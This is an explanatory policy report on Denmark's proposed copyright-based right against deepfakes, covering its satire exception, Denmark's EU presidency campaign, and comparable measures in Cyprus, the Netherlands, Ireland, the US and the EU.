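### Who would draw the line

A platform that receives Stampe's notice has more reason to remove the video than to keep it online. It risks liability and attention from regulators if it leaves an illegal video up, whereas removing a lawful one means losing a single post and possibly facing a complaint. The DSA requires the platform to give the uploader reasons for the removal, and larger platforms must also offer an internal appeal, but the platform does not have to hear the uploader's side before removing the video.

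The Danish experts complained that platforms remove too little. But in the experiment Portante D'Alessandro describes, X removed every image that researchers had reported under US copyright law. X may have handled those reports with little scrutiny, and a platform that treated section 73a notices the same way would remove some lawful satire. Politicians and celebrities might benefit most because their staff can write persuasive notices, even though they are the people satirists have the strongest reasons to imitate.

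The satire exception also weakens the bill's main practical advantage, which is that a moderator could check a notice about an ordinary fake largely by watching the video. If the video is labelled as satire, the moderator also has to weigh its main purpose and the seriousness of any danger. That looks much like the detailed legal examination that a notice is supposed to make unnecessary. People spreading malicious fakes would therefore have a reason to label them as satire. A platform might still remove such a video to be safe, but it could also argue that the notice had not made the illegality clear.

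Stampe accepted that it would be difficult to distinguish satire from videos that use satire as an excuse for something illegal. She said the courts would decide, and added that she respected Denmark's "very strong tradition of satire". Danish courts already make similar judgements under the Criminal Code. Mathiasen and colleagues also mention a copyright case in which the Supreme Court sided with a newspaper that had published a picture of the Little Mermaid sculpture wearing a face mask during the Covid pandemic.

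That case also shows how long such an answer can take. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023, about three years after the picture appeared, and two lower courts had already found against the newspaper. A newspaper can afford a case that long, but someone who runs a small satire page probably cannot. If a platform removed the page's video in the last week of an election campaign, a victory in court would come too late to matter.

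## Denmark's campaign for EU-wide rules

A takedown under the Danish bill may apply only in Denmark, so the government had a practical reason to want the same rule elsewhere. It also had a good opportunity to ask for one from July to December 2025, when Denmark held the rotating Council presidency and chaired the meetings of EU ministers. The presidency sets agendas, writes discussion papers and looks for compromises, but it cannot propose EU laws. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can.

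Jakob Engel-Schmidt, then culture minister, urged other governments and the EU to adopt similar measures, according to Tech Policy Press. In public he often spoke about artists. At his ministry's conference on copyright and AI on 18 September 2025, he told reporters that if every citizen could deepfake or copy artists' work, "you take the livelihood away from the artistic community". Denmark's formal questions to other governments also emphasised artists.

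### What Denmark asked the other governments

On 27 June 2025, the day after the Danish parties reached their agreement, Denmark sent out the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). The CDSM Directive is the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and its Article 15 gives press publishers a right over the online use of their articles. Of the 22 questions for governments, seven concerned press publishers, eleven concerned AI and the licensing of copyrighted material, and only the last four concerned image, voice and likeness.

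In those four questions, Denmark asked what problems performers faced, whether national law protected their distinguishing features, and what their contracts provided. It then asked whether governments saw a need for an EU likeness right that would let performers choose whether to license their features.

Denmark did not ask about a right for everybody, the best-known part of its own bill, so the replies show little about support for protecting private individuals. Denmark also described the right as something to license, which invited the objection that Hugenholtz would raise that August.

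### How they replied

Twenty of the 27 member states answered the questions on likeness, according to the Council of the European Union's draft summary of 12 November 2025. MLex's *Make adjustments to AI copyright laws, EU governments say* (2025) reported that, in the final version, 21 governments had replied to at least some of the questionnaire. The summary does not show which countries gave which answers, and its "majority" means a majority of those that replied.

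Most of these governments had no specific rules on AI copies of performers and relied instead on constitutional rights and on civil, criminal and data protection law. Five considered civil and data protection rules sufficient for individual cases, and three knew of no such problem in their country. One had recently made it a crime to unlawfully spread AI-generated or altered content and was considering further measures in copyright law.

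Governments passed on two main complaints from performers. Film producers and other companies might use old recordings to generate new performances, which could leave the performers with less work. AI developers were also training models on performances without permission or payment. Performers had few ways to detect either practice.

The answers about contracts are the most useful evidence on whether a new right would help. A few governments reported agreements that banned digital replicas or required consent and extra pay. Others reported broad "buy-out" clauses, and contracts predating AI that might give producers extensive rights over a performer's voice or image. Performers without bargaining power might lose a new right through the same clauses.

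Most governments were cautious about an EU right in performers' likeness. Many wanted to examine existing law first, and some thought the real difficulty was enforcement. Several argued that likeness belongs to civil law and personality rights, not intellectual property. Others supported exploring an EU instrument because it could give performers the same control and licensing opportunities in every member state. Legal scholars who reviewed the Danish draft had been divided in much the same way.

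### What Denmark reported in December

Denmark published its conclusions on 8 December 2025 in the Council of the European Union's stocktaking paper. Denmark again reported that most governments were cautious about a right for performers. But it added that member states had generally shown interest in its proposal for better protection against digital imitations of personal characteristics, a point missing from the likeness section of the November draft.

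The two findings are compatible, since a government can want better protection without wanting a new intellectual property right. The second finding is weaker evidence, though, because Denmark was reporting on interest in its own proposal and gave no figures. The December paper covered the working party's meetings as well as the written replies, so the interest may have come up in the meetings.

The paper's section on AI licensing records stronger support for action. A majority of the governments that replied wanted immediate further action on licensing, and Denmark listed seven possible changes to EU rules. Denmark gave no such list for likeness, noting only that some governments wanted any EU initiative to complement existing law, improve enforcement across borders and prevent undue commercial exploitation of personal identity.

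### The ministers' declaration

Denmark obtained much broader support for a shorter text. At an informal meeting in Copenhagen on 4 November 2025, it presented its EU Presidency's *Declaration on the necessity of culture and media as a safeguard* (2025). The last of its seven guiding principles is that citizens "must be protected against digital replicas of their personal characteristics without consent". Every member state except Hungary signed the declaration, as did Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The principle covers all citizens, so it is closer to the Danish bill's general protection than the questionnaire was.

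The declaration is not legally binding. Ministers cannot pass EU law at an informal meeting, and a binding law on this subject would normally need a Commission proposal and the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council. The signatories did not promise to change their national laws, and they set no deadline and appointed nobody to check on progress. In the Irish government's *Minister of State McConalogue represents Ireland at meeting of EU Culture*, Charlie McConalogue described the text as a political declaration.

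The principle also leaves open who must protect citizens and how. A minister from a country with strong personality rights could sign it and say the country already complied. This helps explain why so many governments could endorse the principle while most of those that answered the questionnaire hesitated over a new right. The principle is only one sentence long and does not address harder questions, such as how to treat satire.

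Likeness was also a small part of the meeting. According to *Declaration on the necessity of culture and media as a safeguard* (Foged, 2026), Engel-Schmidt presented a report by a Danish expert group on copyright and AI. Two of its recommendations were considered especially relevant for EU legislation, but neither would help people depicted in deepfakes. One was mandatory arbitration in disputes over press publishers' rights, and the other was a clarification that a company offering an AI system communicates to the public the content on which it trained the system.

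### Cyprus copied the Danish draft

The clearest case of Danish influence is Cyprus, whose parliament amended its copyright law in March 2026. The new provisions closely follow the Danish bill, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. Both contain one protection for performers and another for everyone, with a similar exception for satire and criticism. Cyprus became the first member state to legislate expressly against deepfakes through copyright law, seven months before the Danish bill reached Denmark's parliament.

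The Cypriot law is tougher in some respects. It includes criminal penalties, which the Danish draft excluded, and lets both performers and private individuals claim damages under copyright rules. It also fills a larger gap, because Cyprus has no general personality right or right to one's own image.

The Cypriot parliament passed its law without public consultation or debate. The text leaves unclear whether people can license or sell the new right, so exploitative contracts remain a risk. According to Wolters Kluwer, such national rights also undermine the EU's efforts to make intellectual property law more uniform, and a coordinated European response based on dignity instead of property would be more coherent. This view supports Denmark's call for common rules but not its property-based model.

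### The Dutch bill came first

The Dutch bill resembles the Danish one but was not based on it. According to Visser's *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (2026), Rosemarijn Dral, a member of parliament, based the Dutch bill on an article published in October 2024, eight months before the Danish agreement.

Dral's bill would go further than Denmark's. The text on the Dutch consultation site Internetconsultatie.nl gives everyone an exclusive right to authorise the making, copying, selling and broadcasting of a deepfake of themselves. Unlike the Danish rule, it could therefore apply to a fake video that its maker never shared. According to the explanatory memorandum on the same site, existing protection is too unclear, too fragmented and too hard for citizens to find out about, and so are the rules for people who want to permit a deepfake. Licensing is therefore an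 open aim of the bill.

The Dutch proposal has met the same criticism as Denmark's. In *Het naburig deepfakerecht voorbij*, Valk (2026) compared the two bills and drew on a survey of the Dutch music sector. He considered the Dutch bill's right for everyone particularly flawed, partly because he thought existing law was adequate.

Progress has been slow. In January 2026, members of the Dutch lower house asked in written questions when they could expect the bill (Tweede Kamer, 2026). *Deepfakes: what can you do about them?*, published by a law firm some time after March 2026, describes the bill as still "on the table".

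### Ireland's reported intention to follow

Ireland's position matters more than most countries' because large platforms are based there. If Ireland adopted a similar rule, those platforms could no longer use their country-of-origin argument against the Danish law.

According to Karttunen, Engel-Schmidt said that Ireland had announced that it intended to follow the Danish rules. The public evidence for this is thin. IrishCentral reported in mid-2025 that Ireland was "set to follow Denmark", but its unnamed sources confirmed only that Patrick O'Donovan, the Irish culture minister, had asked to meet Engel-Schmidt. One of them said that the Danish plan sounded "quite interesting".

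Irish politicians have instead proposed several ideas. Malcolm Byrne, a member of parliament for the governing party Fianna Fáil, introduced a Protection of Voice and Image Bill in April 2025, two months before the Danish agreement. The bill would make it a crime to knowingly exploit another person's name, image, voice or likeness without consent, according to The Irish Times' *Calls to fast track Bill to criminalise harmful misuse of someone’s voice* (2026). The head of the Irish parliament's AI committee asked the government to speed up the bill in January 2026, after the Grok scandal on X.

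Ireland's AI advisory council recommended that the government consider a law against creating deepfakes of people without their consent, according to *Ireland joins Denmark to regulate AI generated deepfakes*. A ban on creation would differ from the Danish bill, despite that headline. The closest Irish match comes from the opposition Social Democrats. Their leader, Holly Cairns, said the party was drafting a law to give people "copyright like ownership" of their body and voice, according to The Journal's *SocDems' proposal to tackle deepfakes*.

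### Other ways to regulate deepfakes

A criminal offence like the one in Byrne's bill deters more strongly than the Danish rule, but prosecutors would have to identify the offender and prove they acted knowingly. A victim who mainly wants a video taken down may gain more from a civil rule. A bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives would combine the two approaches by giving victims a faster civil remedy against unauthorised use of their digital likeness and strengthening the criminal law on sexual deepfakes.

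In 2025, the United States Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The NO FAKES bill is closer to the Danish plan because it would give people a licensable right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Senators first introduced it in 2024, before the Danish proposal, and it had not become law when Hugenholtz discussed it on the Kluwer Copyright Blog in August 2025.

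The EU has adopted a narrower measure. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI applications that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. France and Spain pressed for the ban with support from Germany and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*, which does not mention a Danish role.

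The ban and the Danish bill cover different problems. Unlike the bill, the ban applies to the tools that people use to make sexual deepfakes, but it does not cover a fake speech by a politician or a cloned singing voice. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the ban in May 2026, months after the Grok scandal. Governments evidently found it easier to agree on prohibiting one serious harm than on giving everyone a right to their likeness.

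### Prospects for an EU law

In her January 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, Karttunen considered whether the Danish approach could be a model for the EU. She credited Denmark with drawing attention to the risks of deepfakes but did not endorse its use of copyright law, noting that some experts preferred to focus on enforcing existing rules. She also suggested that the initiative might show the need for a new EU-wide category of illegal content.

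Such a category would solve problems that national laws cannot. With a common definition, a victim could send one notice and expect the video to be removed throughout the EU. The dispute over whether Danish or Irish law applies would also matter much less. The category would not need to be part of copyright law to achieve this.

The most obvious opening for Denmark's own model is the review of the 2019 copyright directive, which the Commission could begin from June 2026. Pressure to change EU copyright law has grown. On 10 March 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, prepared by the German member Axel Voss, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. But its main concern was AI companies' use of copyrighted works. *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (Lacourt, 2026) explains that members wanted more transparency and fair payment for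 rights holders. They also recommended additional rules on licensing, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

The resolution was non-legislative, so it did not change the law. The European Commission welcomed it in July in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Spain and seven other countries, not including Denmark, also asked other countries' culture ministers to support a review of the copyright rules, according to GESAC, which represents European authors' societies. The first issue Spain raised was the exception that lets AI developers copy works for text and data mining.

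A review could still address likeness, especially for performers, whose existing rights come from EU copyright law. It is much less likely to produce a likeness right for everyone, because the Commission would have to drop its February objection to the Danish draft.

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July 2026. In an October opinion article for the Irish Examiner, *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes: Is this a model for the EU?*, Karen Rønde argued that the Danish proposal offered Europe a valuable starting point. It is unclear whether Ireland has taken up the idea. Ireland's term ends on 31 December, the day before Denmark hopes its own law will take effect.
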